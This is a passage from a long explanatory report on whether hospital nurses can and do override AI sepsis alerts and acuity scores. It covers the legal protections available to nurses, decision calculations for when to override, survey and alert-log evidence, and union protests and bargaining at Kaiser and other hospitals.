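It is also uncertain whether the fluids would have harmed her. Murali, in *Fluid Administration in End-Stage Renal Disease for Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, notes that physicians often hesitate to give dialysis patients a large dose because it can cause fluid in the lungs and respiratory failure. But these patients can look overloaded with fluid while having too little in their blood vessels, and some studies have found equivalent outcomes with and without the full dose. Hart had good grounds for objecting, and a physician might still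 have chosen to give the fluids, but the patient needed a prescriber to consider her kidneys first.

Neither account mentions any discipline, and Scientific American described Hart in early 2026 as having worked at St. Rose for 14 years. He was lucky that a physician was within earshot, because otherwise he would have been arguing with a charge nurse whose position was supported by the alert and the written protocol.

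Like St. Rose, UC Davis says that its software doesn't replace clinical judgment, and that "ultimate decision-making authority resides with the human physicians and nurses". A nurse could quote such a statement if a manager tried to discipline her for an override. But if she follows a bad alert, the hospital can use the same statement to say the decision was hers. Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for a tool's errors.

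### When an override is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows why nurses so often comply with alerts they doubt. Suppose an alert is false with probability p. Complying with a false alert costs the patient h, such as a needless blood draw. Overriding a true alert costs D, such as a delay in treating sepsis. Overriding is better on average only if

p × h > (1 − p) × D

or, put another way, if D is less than p ÷ (1 − p) times as large as h.

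When the University of Michigan tested Epic's first sepsis model, 88 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. At that rate, a nurse who knows only that the alert has fired should comply if missing a case of sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as following a false alert (0.88 ÷ 0.12), even though the alert is probably wrong. With the second version at Oregon, 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so the limit falls to just under three times.

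A nurse has normally examined the patient and read the chart, so her p may be well above or below the average for all alerts. The limit is 19 when p is 0.95 and 99 when p is 0.99.

In Beebe's case, h was a blood draw and D was an untreated infection in a man with leukemia. If D was 200 times h, which is a guess, she would have needed to be more than 99.5 percent sure that he didn't have sepsis to justify skipping the draw. Drawing the blood was probably the right decision, even though she was right about the alert. The stronger complaint is that she believed she had no choice.

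The calculation gives a different result for Hart. The fluids could have done serious harm, and refusing them risked less than ignoring the alert would have, because a physician could treat the low blood pressure in another way. For him, p was the probability that a large dose of fluid was wrong for this woman, whether or not she had sepsis. A nurse could therefore sensibly follow a protocol through the blood tests and object to the next step, but a rule that treats the protocol as a single package makes that harder.

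Calling the physician may be better than complying or overriding. If h is 1, D is 5 and p is still 0.88, the expected loss is 0.88 for complying and 0.60 for overriding. If the time lost to a call counts as 0.1 and the physician reaches the right answer, calling has the smallest loss. That advantage disappears if the physician takes an hour to call back.

So far the calculation counts only harm to the patient. Now suppose the nurse expects a penalty if she overrides a true alert, and minds it as much as 4 units of harm. The expected harm of overriding, as she weighs it, is now 0.12 × 9, or 1.08, so she complies, even though overriding would be better for the patient. She is much less likely to face a penalty for an unnecessary blood test. Fear of a penalty can have this effect even if the hospital never disciplines anyone, as long as nurses believe it might.

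This undermines the reasoning behind many alerts. In a federal webinar transcribed by the Quality Reporting Center (2015), a hospital presenter said that its sepsis alerts were "overly sensitive with specificity provided by clinician or nurse interview". The software was supposed to flag too many patients, and staff were supposed to rule some of them out. That works only if nurses feel free to overrule an alert. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a trauma center in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Clinicians quoted in the same article warned that penalties for overriding the algorithm would make nurses rely on it more.

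### The federal sepsis measure

Sepsis protocols are strict partly because the federal measure, SEP-1, is all-or-nothing, so a hospital gets no credit for a case if staff miss one required step, such as the blood cultures. Under the 2018 definition, reproduced in Sepsis Alliance's *SEP 1 Core Measure*, staff must test lactate, draw blood cultures and give antibiotics within three hours, then repeat the lactate test within six hours if the first result was high. Patients who have low blood pressure at the start or are in septic shock also need 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram of body weight, which is 1.8 liters for a 60-kilogram woman.

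Hospitals care about this number, and companies sell software to improve it. The American Hospital Association hosts a case study by the vendor Mednition, *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI*, which describes a rise from 54 to 90 percent after the hospital combined the company's triage software with a nurse-led protocol. Mednition also credits the software with empowering nurses and reducing their workload. But a compliance rate doesn't measure whether nurses were free to say that a step was wrong for a particular patient.

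The deadlines put pressure on individual nurses too. If a physician takes an hour to answer a question about an alert, a third of the time allowed for antibiotics is gone. SEP-1 covers only patients the hospital eventually diagnoses with sepsis, so skipping a step for a patient who never had it doesn't hurt the hospital's figures. But nobody knows at the time which patients will turn out to have sepsis, so the safest way to protect the figures is to treat every flagged patient.

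SEP-1 is now more flexible on fluids than a strict protocol might suggest. Prevalska and colleagues (2023) report that concern about the harms of too much fluid led to more scrutiny of the standard dose. The international sepsis guidelines changed their recommendation for that dose from strong to weak, citing low-quality evidence. Since January 2022, according to ICD10monitor's *Important Update*, SEP-1 has accepted a smaller volume if a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant documents the reason. Federal guidance from the Quality Reporting Center (2024) lists kidney failure and concern about fluid overload among the acceptable reasons, and a related set of answers from the center confirms that there is no minimum volume.

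Withholding the full dose from Hart's patient therefore need not have counted against St. Rose under SEP-1, provided a physician wrote down why. This assumes the incident happened after the change, and the published accounts give no date. A note by Hart would not have been enough, because bedside registered nurses cannot document the exception.

Hospital software reflects this division of authority. *Sepsis Activation Process and Bundle Requirements*, from Loma Linda University's medical center in California, describes a prompt that asks the provider to finish the fluids or document an exclusion. Houston Methodist's *Sepsis Order Sets Updated* describes a screen where the person ordering a smaller dose selects a reason. Both designs make it easy to depart from the standard dose, but only for the person writing the order. A nurse who notices the dialysis catheter has to tell the prescriber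 before the fluid goes in.

Patients can also decline the fluids, which removes the case from the measure. A nurse can't decide for a patient, but in California her duty as an advocate extends to his wishes, and she can make sure he knows he can decline.

### Discipline, licenses and lawsuits

Nurses' fear of punishment is easy to document, but there seems to be no published court decision or news report about a nurse who lost her job, license or a malpractice case because she overrode a sepsis alert or an acuity score. This is only weak evidence that overriding is safe for the nurse, because employers seldom publish disciplinary decisions and Texas keeps its peer review confidential. Nurses who comply, as Beebe did, also never find out whether the threat would have been carried out.

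The closest litigated case, *Nosal-Tabor v. Sharp Chula Vista Medical Center* (California Court of Appeal, 2015), did not involve a score. In 2011, the hospital introduced "nurse-led" heart stress tests, with no physician in the room. Karen Nosal-Tabor, a cardiology nurse there, repeatedly refused to perform them. She argued that the tests amounted to practicing medicine and that the hospital lacked the standardized procedure that would have made them legal for nurses. The hospital disciplined her and then fired her in April 2012, saying she had refused to do her lawful job.

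The trial court ruled for the hospital without a trial, and in August 2015 the appeals court reversed that ruling. State guidelines list 11 things a standardized procedure must contain, and the hospital's documents lacked three of them: a method for checking that nurses remained competent, a way to record which nurses could do the tests, and a provision for periodic review. A jury could therefore find that the hospital had wrongly fired her for refusing to do something unlawful. The decision didn't settle whether she would win, and it came more than three years after she lost her job.

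A California nurse could use the same argument against a sepsis protocol, because any protocol that lets nurses start treatment without a physician's order has to meet the same 11 requirements. But the argument doesn't depend on whether the alert was right, so if the hospital's paperwork is complete, the nurse has to show that the treatment would break some other law.

The case also shows that obeying can put a nurse's license at risk. California's nursing board warned Nosal-Tabor that she and her colleagues could face discipline if they did the tests without a proper procedure. But according to the hospital, her supervisors and a union representative had told her that the tests were within her scope of practice. A bedside nurse is unlikely to be able to resolve such a disagreement during a shift.

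Employer discipline can lead to trouble with a licensing board. In Texas, an employer that fires a nurse over a practice error, or suspends her for seven days or more, must report her to the state board, according to the Texas Board of Nursing's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The rule would apply to a hospital that treated an override as a practice error and punished it that severely.

A malpractice case usually depends on what a reasonably careful nurse would have done. If a nurse wrongly overrides an alert, the patient's lawyer will have a time-stamped warning, a written protocol and her decision to ignore both. Following the alert is not a complete defense either, and it may not excuse a nurse who gives two liters of fluid to a patient with a visible dialysis catheter.

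Criminal charges are a much more remote risk. Fortune (2022) calls the criminalization of medical errors "incredibly rare" in its coverage of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was prosecuted for a medication error that led to a patient's death. The error did not involve a risk score, but the case helps explain why nurses worry about being left to take the blame. Vanderbilt University Medical Center fired her within a month of the death, settled with the family and did not report the error to state or federal officials, though the law required it to.

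Hospital employees can also get into trouble for raising broader concerns about AI. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* describes a lawsuit by Traci Tamiko Eto, who joined the Mayo Clinic in 2023 to help build safeguards for its AI. She says the hospital demoted and then fired her for raising concerns about how it was introducing the technology. These are allegations, and she was not a bedside nurse overriding a score, but retaliation claims about hospital AI have begun to reach the courts.

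### Safe harbor in Texas

Texas lets nurses object formally before they act, through a process called safe harbor. The Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) lets a nurse who believes an instruction would violate her duty to a patient ask a committee at her workplace to review it. Her employer may not punish her for asking in good faith. While the review is pending, she may follow the instruction, and the state board can't discipline her for doing so.

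A nurse has to request safe harbor before she acts. The Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020) explains that she gives her supervisor a short written request, then writes a full account before leaving work. If a patient needs her at once, she can make the request aloud, and the supervisor must write it down. A written request is safer because an oral one is valid under the statute only if both the nurse and the supervisor sign the supervisor's record of it. A supervisor's refusal to sign does not invalidate a written request, according to the board's *Safe Harbor Quick Request Form* (2017).

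Nurses make up three-quarters of the committee, and only registered nurses vote when it reviews a registered nurse. Nobody with authority over the nurse's job may be a member. If Beebe had worked in Texas, she could have requested a review, drawn the blood and learned later whether the committee agreed with her. That would have protected her, but the patient would still have had the blood test.

Texas also lets a nurse refuse an act that she believes in good faith would violate the nursing law or the board's rules, if she says so at the time to the person giving the instruction. The rules include a duty to keep patients safe, so Hart could probably have relied on this. An employer that wants to discipline a nurse for refusing must consider the committee's finding. The finding isn't binding if a nurse administrator believes in good faith that the committee was mistaken about the nurse's duty,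 but the administrator must record the reasons.

If a dispute is about whether a physician's order was medically reasonable, the hospital's medical staff or medical director makes the final decision on that question. Physicians usually help write sepsis protocols, so an objection to one could be decided by the people who approved it.

Safe harbor can also apply to acuity scores, since the board lists unsafe staffing and patient acuity among the situations in which a nurse might use it. She would normally work the shift while the committee considered her request, because her supervisor would usually have a reasonable basis for thinking the assignment acceptable. The score and the number of patients would stay the same during that shift, and a finding in her favor wouldn't oblige the hospital to change the scoring rules. Safe harbor doesn't affect her civil or criminal liability, so a patient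 could still sue her. Employers with fewer than eight nurses don't have to set up a committee.

### Complaints and refusals in California

California's main protection covers complaints. The California Health and Safety Code's *Section 1278.5* (2021) forbids a health facility to retaliate against a worker who has presented a grievance, complaint or report to the facility, its accreditor or a government agency, or who has cooperated in an official investigation. If the facility acts against a worker within 120 days of a complaint that responsible managers knew about, the law presumes retaliation unless the facility produces evidence of another reason. A worker who suffers retaliation can get her job back, with lost wages and legal costs. The facility can face a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and a willful violation is a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $75,000. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities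 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, still lists the protection.

The statute doesn't mention refusing an instruction or overriding a score. If a nurse tells her manager that following a sepsis alert would be unsafe for a patient and then doesn't give the fluids, her complaint is protected, but the hospital can say it is disciplining her for not giving them. Sharp Chula Vista made a similar defense when it said it had fired Nosal-Tabor for not doing her job. The law also excludes nursing homes and other long-term care facilities, which have a separate statute, as the California Department of Public Health reminded them in *AFL 18 11*.

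Another state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, does protect refusals, but only if the refused act would violate a statute or regulation. Treatment based on a mistaken alert may be poor care without being illegal. A nurse might argue that giving it would breach the regulation that requires her to act as the patient's advocate, but the Nosal-Tabor decision didn't address that argument.

National Nurses United wants nurses to have an explicit right to override AI when clinically appropriate, "without the threat of discipline or discharge". California's A.B. 2575 also addresses this concern. Under section 1278.5 alone, a nurse is better protected if she reports her objection in writing before she skips the step, but she may not have time to do so if her patient's blood pressure is falling.

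## What surveys show about overriding

The cases of Beebe and Hart show what can happen when a nurse disagrees with software, but not how often nurses find that they can't overrule it. The most widely repeated numbers on this come from National Nurses United, which surveyed its own members. More than 2,300 registered nurses answered between January 18 and March 4, 2024, and the union published the results in May.

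### The union's figures

Many of the percentages cover only nurses who work with a particular kind of software. The figures in the table come from the National Nurses United press release, converted where possible to percentages of all respondents.

| Finding | Nurses it covers | Share of those nurses | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI | All | 60% | 60% |
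| Employer uses software to score acuity | All | 50% | 50% |
| Acuity score doesn't match their own assessment | Those whose employer uses such software | 69% | About 35% |
| Software produces their hand-off reports | All | About 12% | About 12% |
| Automated hand-off doesn't match their own assessment | Those whose employer uses automated hand-offs | 48% | About 6% |
| Can't modify scores that predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge | Those in facilities that use such scores | 40% | Unknown |
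| Can't change software-generated assessments such as pain scores and wound ratings | Those in facilities with devices that capture images or sound | 29% | Unknown |

About a third of the respondents, or roughly 800 nurses, worked with acuity software and disagreed with its scores. The union didn't publish how many worked with the tools in the last two rows. If half of the respondents had predictive scores at work, the 40 percent would come to about 460 nurses, a fifth of the total.

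Only those last two rows concern overriding. In both, a large minority of nurses said they couldn't change the software's output.

### How the numbers changed in the retelling

According to the press release, the 29 percent figure applies only where devices capture images or sound from patients, and the union's examples are pain scores and wound assessments. In the union's magazine, Hwang puts the figure directly after the finding about acuity scores and describes it as nurses who "could not override the system", so a reader would naturally misread it as the share of nurses who can't override an acuity score.

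Neither version gives a figure for how many nurses can change an acuity score. This is a serious gap, because more nurses in the survey disagreed with acuity scores than with any other output the union asked about, and those scores affect staffing.

News coverage also changed the description of the 40 percent. The union described them as nurses who were unable to modify a score, but Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* described them as nurses who "cannot override the prediction". The two descriptions can differ a great deal in practice, because a nurse who can't edit a sepsis score may still be free to decide that her patient doesn't have sepsis. An article in the journal American Nurse went further and said that "most can't override the algorithm", but no figure the union published supports "most". Other outlets were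 more careful, and Advisory Board, a health care research company, reported both figures for the correct groups.

### Who answered, and why the union asked

About 1 percent of the roughly 225,000 nurses the union represents took part. A random sample of 2,300 would usually give a result within about two percentage points of the true figure, but the union has not explained how it recruited respondents or how many nurses it invited, and it doesn't appear to have published the questionnaire.

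Nurses who are angry about software are probably more willing to fill in a union survey about it. If only 20 percent of the members who work with predictive scores couldn't modify them, but those nurses were a little under three times as likely as the others to respond, the survey would show 40 percent. The published material isn't enough to rule out a response that lopsided.

The union also had a stake in the result. Its executive director wrote in *Humanity is the heart of nursing* (Castillo, 2024) that it had launched the survey "to give us more data in our fight". In her *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), given to US senators a few months before the survey began, she had asked for a legal right to override AI. She gave a good reason for it, saying that AI companies and hospitals cite the right to override as grounds for holding clinicians liable for harm, while limiting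 clinicians' ability to understand the software or decide how it is used.

An organization with a cause can still run an honest survey, and the union deserves credit for asking a question that hospitals and consultants have mostly not asked. The survey might even understate some problems, because union nurses have contracts and representatives, and nurses without a union may find it harder to challenge a score.

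### What "cannot" means

National Nurses United has quoted only one survey item word for word, a statement that the nurse trusts her employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. People tend to agree with statements they are shown in surveys, so the 60 percent who disagreed is, if anything, an underestimate. The published results on acuity scores are harder to interpret. A nurse could say that her assessments "don't match" the software's because they differ every day or because they differed badly once. The 69 percent who reported a mismatch also can't be broken down to show how many thought the scores were too low, which is the union's main complaint.

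A bigger problem with the questions about changing a score is that a nurse may be unable to change one for different reasons. The software may have no field for it, a hospital rule may forbid it, or she may fear the consequences. These need different remedies. A developer can add a field and a hospital can rewrite a rule, but neither change does much for a nurse who expects her manager to punish her.

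A yes-or-no survey answer can also be unreliable. Beebe and her hospital disagreed about whether she needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert, so two nurses on her unit could honestly have given opposite answers.

The 40 percent is also surprisingly low if the question meant typing a new number over a risk score, since nurses generally can't do that. Some of the other 60 percent may have meant that they could correct a wrong blood pressure, write a note or ignore the score. Others may not have known. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that they have real authority over the scores.

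Nurses also have to know which software they work with, and Hwang reports that employers usually don't announce when a product uses AI. In the *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025* (2025) by AMN Healthcare, a company that supplies hospitals with temporary staff, 28 percent of nurses called themselves familiar with AI in health care and 46 percent unfamiliar. The union's figure of 50 percent for acuity software is the share of nurses who believe their employer uses it, so the true share could be higher.

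### What other surveys asked

The consulting firm McKinsey and the American Nurses Foundation, the charitable arm of the American Nurses Association, surveyed 7,200 nurses in March 2024, as the union was finishing its survey. The responses look much more favorable to the technology than those the union collected. Sixty-four percent of nurses wanted more AI tools at work, and 42 percent were hopeful that AI would improve the quality of care, while 23 percent were uncomfortable about what it could mean for patients.

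These results don't contradict the union's, because McKinsey asked about eight possible uses, including medication management and summarizing records, and a nurse can want help with her notes while resenting an acuity score she can't correct. In McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, 38 percent of respondents rated AI for diagnosis and clinical decision support, the kind of software that produces sepsis alerts, "very risky", the highest share for any use. Asked what would ease their concerns, 73 percent chose having nurses help design the tools. McKinsey published nothing on whether nurses could override the tools they already had.

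McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports a newer survey of more than 500 US nurses. More than 80 percent thought AI could improve patient care at least somewhat, but only 16 percent expected a significant improvement. Accuracy was still the top concern, cited by 33 percent, compared with 61 percent in 2024. The two numbers probably don't measure the same thing, so the drop may not reflect a gain in trust. Among concerns in the newer survey, McKinsey ranks lack of human interaction second at 18 percent and lack of knowledge sixth at 22 percent, an order that makes no sense if both percentages are on one scale.

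McKinsey recommends redesigning nursing work around AI, and it advises organizations on changes of this kind. It so treats nurses' lack of trust as the main barrier to adoption. But a nurse whose sepsis alerts are wrong three times out of four may be right to distrust them.

Nurse.org also asked nurses about AI in its 2026 survey. According to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 25 percent had used AI tools at work in the previous 30 days. The share was 18 percent among emergency nurses and 15 percent among intensive care nurses. These figures seem low given the union's finding that half of nurses work where software scores acuity. Part of the explanation may be that nurses don't think of background scoring as using an AI tool.

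In the Nurse.org survey, 22 percent of nurses trusted AI tools to support safe care, and 39 percent were unsure. Trust was 53 percent among nurses who used AI and 12 percent among those who didn't. Using the tools may have increased nurses' trust, or nurses who already trusted the tools may have chosen to use them. Nurses can't opt out of sepsis alerts, so the 53 percent figure may not apply to nurses who receive them.

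Forty percent of the same nurses said they had no meaningful say in choosing AI tools. In a larger international survey by the publisher Elsevier, 41 percent of nurses said decisions about AI rarely or never reflected their views, while only 19 percent of physicians thought nurses' views went unheard, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Nurses feel left out of AI adoption*. Nurses who had no say in choosing a tool may still have the power to overrule it, but those who helped choose it are more likely to know what they are allowed to do with it.

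### A survey about intending to override

The most detailed academic survey on the subject is *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026). In early 2025, 239 of the 271 nurses approached at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, completed its questionnaire, which included eight short scenarios. In one, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse rates from 1 to 5 how likely she would be to dismiss the alert and carry on with her plan. The eight ratings are added together for a total between 8 and 40.

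Nurses with the least alert fatigue averaged 9.4, close to the minimum, and those with the most averaged 18.9. Clej and colleagues classify 32 percent of the nurses as resistant to AI, but even the most fatigued nurses averaged below the scale's midpoint of 24, so on average they still leaned toward following the software. The researchers also formed their groups from measures of workload and well-being, such as moral distress and sleep, and labeled them by trust in AI only afterwards, so the "resistant" nurses might fairly be called exhausted instead.

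Nurses who felt less safe speaking up in their teams had a stronger intention to override. This seems surprising, since fear should make nurses comply. One possible explanation is that nurses who don't dare question an alert openly find it easier to dismiss it. The survey can't test this, because it was done at a single point in time and the researchers had no records of how nurses responded to real alerts. Only about a fifth of the nurses had any formal introduction to the AI tools, so many of them were partly guessing how they would behave.

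Interviews suggest that nurses may not see the software as taking over their decisions. In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, 13 of 14 nurses described AI tools as supporting their decisions, and one said, "It helps, not decides". The sample is too small to establish how common that view is, and the answer depends on whether the tool gives advice that a nurse can ignore or an alert that starts a protocol.

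### What hospital logs record

Electronic record logs show that nurses dismiss many alerts. *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* reports that nurses at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta saw 532,265 alerts that interrupted their work in the first half of 2022 and acted on 7.9 percent of them. A small team led by a nurse who specialized in computer systems then rewrote or retimed the worst alerts, testing new versions with nurses on the wards. In the second half of the year, nurses saw 308,846 alerts and acted on 16 percent.

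Nurses acted on about 49,000 alerts after the redesign, up from about 42,000, although they saw far fewer alerts overall. The project took about 74 hours of staff time and saved nurses an estimated 83 hours a month, assuming each alert takes eight seconds. The low rate of action in early 2022 was largely due to the alerts themselves, and the hospital could fix much of the problem with little staff time.

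In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Mayo Clinic researchers count an alert as overridden if staff neither accepted nor acknowledged it. In the first half of 2023, the override rate was 86 percent for reminders to nurses about discharge planning and nutrition screening, and 98 percent for an alert about suicidal thoughts, which fired 141,431 times.

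Nurses ignored 98 percent of warnings about suicide, but *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* explains that the alert responded to any diagnosis such as depression on a patient's long-term list, rather than to the reason for the admission, and that nurses could not act on the warning from the alert itself. Most of the alerts in the Atlanta and Mayo studies were reminders to complete a task, so these rates are poor evidence of how often nurses reject a prediction.

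Alert logs can also omit nurses' disagreement. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* (Padilla, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert for women in labor at Stanford's children's hospital. Nurses acknowledged more than 99 percent of its 2,643 alerts in 2019 and 2020. They could respond that the doctor already knew, that they would notify the doctor, that they had treated the patient, or that they were not caring for her. None of these responses let them record that the alert was wrong. Padilla and colleagues warn that nurses may acknowledge an alert without reading it, and they did not check whether nurses who said they would notify a doctor did so.

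Other systems record even less about a nurse's reasons. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) instructs nurses at the Maine hospital system to clear a sepsis alert by clicking a red X. The click alone doesn't show whether the nurse examined the patient and ruled out sepsis or just wanted the alert off her screen.

The University of Michigan's pediatric intensive care unit comes closer to recording real judgments. After an automated sepsis alert, the bedside nurse answers seven questions about the child. A low total stops the process and silences the alert for six hours, while extreme concern on the nurse's part is enough to call the team together. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that nurses completed 503 of these screens in the first winter and stopped the process in 92 percent of them. In the second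 winter, they completed 532 and stopped the process in 98 percent.

Some of the nurses who appeared to reject the alert may have agreed with it but found it late, because the form had no option for a child whom the team was already treating for sepsis. In a survey of the unit's nurses, 65 percent thought the overall process identified patients with sepsis appropriately, a much more favorable view than the log alone would suggest.

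Nurses can therefore dismiss most alerts and still lack power over scores. A nurse needs no authority to dismiss a nutrition reminder but often needs it to raise an acuity score or skip a step in a sepsis protocol, and the published logs barely cover those last two actions.

### What a better measurement would need

Logs alone can't show whether nurses have enough authority, because the share of scores they change depends on two things:

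Share of scores changed = share nurses disagree with × share of those disagreements that lead to a change

Suppose nurses at one hospital disagree with 10 of 200 acuity scores and change all 10. At another, nurses disagree with 100 of 200, and managers let them change 10. Both logs would show that nurses changed 5 percent of the scores, although nurses at the second hospital wanted to change 90 more. To tell the hospitals apart, researchers would have to collect nurses' own ratings before the nurses see the software's, as Womack and colleagues did when they hid Epic's scores.

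A better survey would ask nurses about a particular event, such as the last time they disagreed with a sepsis alert or an acuity score. It would ask what they did, whose permission they needed, whether the patient's care or the staffing changed, and what happened to them afterwards. Researchers should name the product the hospital uses instead of asking about "AI", and list a locked field, a rule, and fear of discipline as separate reasons for not overriding. They should also compare the answers with the hospital's written policy, since a nurse who wrongly believes she needs permission is still constrained.

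A random sample of about 370 nurses who work with a given kind of score would be enough to estimate a figure like the union's 40 percent to within five points either way. If half of all nurses work with that kind of score, the survey would need about 740 responses. Drawing the sample from state license records would include nurses without a union, and publishing the questionnaire and response rate would let hospitals and unions argue about the results instead of the method.

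Reviewers also need to check whether the nurses were right. For a risk score, they can examine the charts of patients whose alerts nurses dismissed, without knowing what the nurse decided, and count how many had sepsis. They should do the same for patients whose nurses complied against their own judgment, because alert logs don't count any needless blood tests and fluids that result as errors. For acuity scores, the closest equivalent would be for observers to record the hours of care that a sample of patients receive and any care that nurses had no time to give.

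## Protest and bargaining

A nurse can dispute one patient's score, but nurses have to act together to change the threshold, the scoring rules or the protocol for everyone. Since 2024, their unions have tried to do so through demonstrations, strikes and contract clauses. The main target has been Kaiser Permanente, the largest private employer in California, which uses both acuity scores and automated alerts. The California Nurses Association represents about 25,000 Kaiser nurses.

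### The April 2024 protest

On April 22, 2024, nurses from across the state demonstrated outside Kaiser's San Francisco Medical Center as Kaiser's international arm opened a conference on integrated care. KQED's *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024) reported a crowd of about 200, many with red signs reading "Patients are not algorithms" and "Trust nurses, not AI". The union had announced "hundreds" in National Nurses United's *California Nurses Association demand patient safeguards against artificial intelligence technology* (2024). Either figure is a small fraction of Kaiser's nurses, but turnout at noon on a Monday is a poor measure of how many agreed with the protest.

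In *California nurses protest ‘untested’ AI as it proliferates in health care*, Blum lists complaints that nurses made to the press. They worried that a chatbot might misunderstand a patient having a heart attack and send him to a pharmacy, though Blum gives no case of this happening. They also said that a vital-signs monitor often raised false alarms, and that Epic's acuity system could leave the next shift short-staffed if nurses charted late. UCLA's experience supports the complaint about charting.

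Nurses also criticized Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor, which searches patients' records at 21 Northern California hospitals and notifies a nursing team when someone is at risk of serious decline. Kaiser said the tool saves about 500 lives a year. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a president of the California Nurses Association, told KQED that it gave inaccurate alarms and missed some patients who were getting worse. These claims are compatible, since a tool can make both kinds of error and still save many people.

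Kaiser's figure is also an argument against the nurses' call to pause the rollout of new AI. If a new tool would save 500 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to about 250 preventable deaths. If it would save none, the delay would do no harm and would spare nurses the extra alerts. Nobody knows in advance whether a new tool will save lives, so a trial with a comparison group, like the ones that tested CONCERN and SCREEN, makes more sense than an open-ended pause.

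In its reply, Kaiser told KQED that physicians and care teams are "always at the center of decision-making" and that it ensures the results of its AI tools "are correct and unbiased". The second claim is too strong, because no alert system is always correct. Robert Pearl, a former chief executive of Kaiser's Northern California physician group, said he agreed with the nurses' concerns, although he was optimistic about what AI could do for patients.

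Blum reports that a spokesperson for UC Davis Medical Center compared one nurse's concerns about false alarms from a patient monitor to "fear-mongering". The monitor was probably the BioButton, which the hospital later dropped. Blum thinks that if hospitals answered nurses like this, it was unsurprising that the nurses organized a protest to be heard.

### Deciding whether, or only how

In the press release, Gutierrez Vo stated the union's demand that workers and unions be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed in the workplace". At the protest, she asked health care companies to meet with nurses before deploying a tool, so that the nurses could review it and make sure it was consistent with patient safety.

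The first version would give the union a veto, which is hard to justify for every product. A union could block software as promising as CONCERN over an unrelated pay dispute. The union has a much better case for a say in how hospitals use a tool. Nurses know how many alerts they can handle in a shift, which ones repeat what the team already knows, and what they will have to drop to answer one. After hearing from its staff, Duke changed who phoned the bedside nurse without having to change the software.

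The union's public demand had softened by the fall of 2026. In National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold informational pickets at 22 California hospitals*, Deb Capistrano, the San Francisco nurse who objected to how Epic's software scores patient education, said that new technology must be tested and regulated, and that Kaiser must "include us in the conversation about its implementation". Local News Matters likewise describes the union as seeking a role in decisions about how Kaiser tests and introduces AI. The union may be asking for more in bargaining than in its public statements. It also wants a right to override AI without the threat of discipline, which neither version of Gutierrez Vo's demand would guarantee.

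### Which disputes were about AI

The main actions since 2024 differ a good deal, though news coverage tends to count any labor dispute in which AI comes up as a protest against AI.

| Date | Action | Main dispute | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | About 200 nurses demonstrate at Kaiser, San Francisco | AI in patient care | The whole subject |
| September 2025 | Nurses picket 22 Kaiser facilities | Layoffs | A second complaint |
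| January 2026 | Nearly 15,000 New York City nurses strike | A new contract | One part of the settlement |
| January 2026 | About 31,000 Kaiser workers strike in California and Hawaii | Alleged bad-faith bargaining, staffing and pay | Agreed five months earlier |
| March 2026 | Kaiser mental health workers strike for a day, with nurses in sympathy | AI in mental health care | The main subject |
| September 2026 | Nurses picket 22 Kaiser facilities | Staffing and AI | Equal billing with staffing |
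| September 2026 | Mass General Brigham nurses rally outside an AI forum | Investment in staff | The setting |
| October 2026 | Nurses at Allegheny General in Pittsburgh authorize a strike | Staffing | One clause of the settlement |

The 2025 pickets came after layoffs in Northern California, according to *Kaiser Permanente nurses hit picket line to protest recent layoffs and AI* (Gomez, 2025). Eric Newsom, an intensive care nurse, told Gomez that "nothing can replace the hands of a nurse". His argument is about replacement, which is a different worry from having to follow a bad alert.

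The New York nurses' strike began at five hospitals in January 2026 (Good Morning America, 2026). Two weeks later, Kaiser workers in a different union walked out over allegations that Kaiser had refused to bargain in good faith, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026). AI was probably not a big obstacle in that dispute, because Kaiser and the coalition that included the workers' union had agreed on AI language the previous August.

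The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which represents Kaiser's therapists and social workers, called the March 2026 strike to protest the company's use of AI in mental health care. The union represents 2,400 clinicians in the region, and the California Nurses Association said that more than 23,000 nurses would join a one-day sympathy strike, according to KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI*. Kaiser replied that the unions were misrepresenting its plans and that many AI tools could give clinicians more time with patients.

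The clinicians were still in talks in July, when National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) accused Kaiser of proposing to take away their voice in its model of care. The union said this would undo protections they won in a ten-week strike in 2022 and open the way to layoffs and "AI-based protocols". These are a union's claims during a negotiation, and Kaiser would presumably describe its proposals differently. But the dispute shows a weakness of contracts, since an employer can try to remove a right whenever the contract expires.

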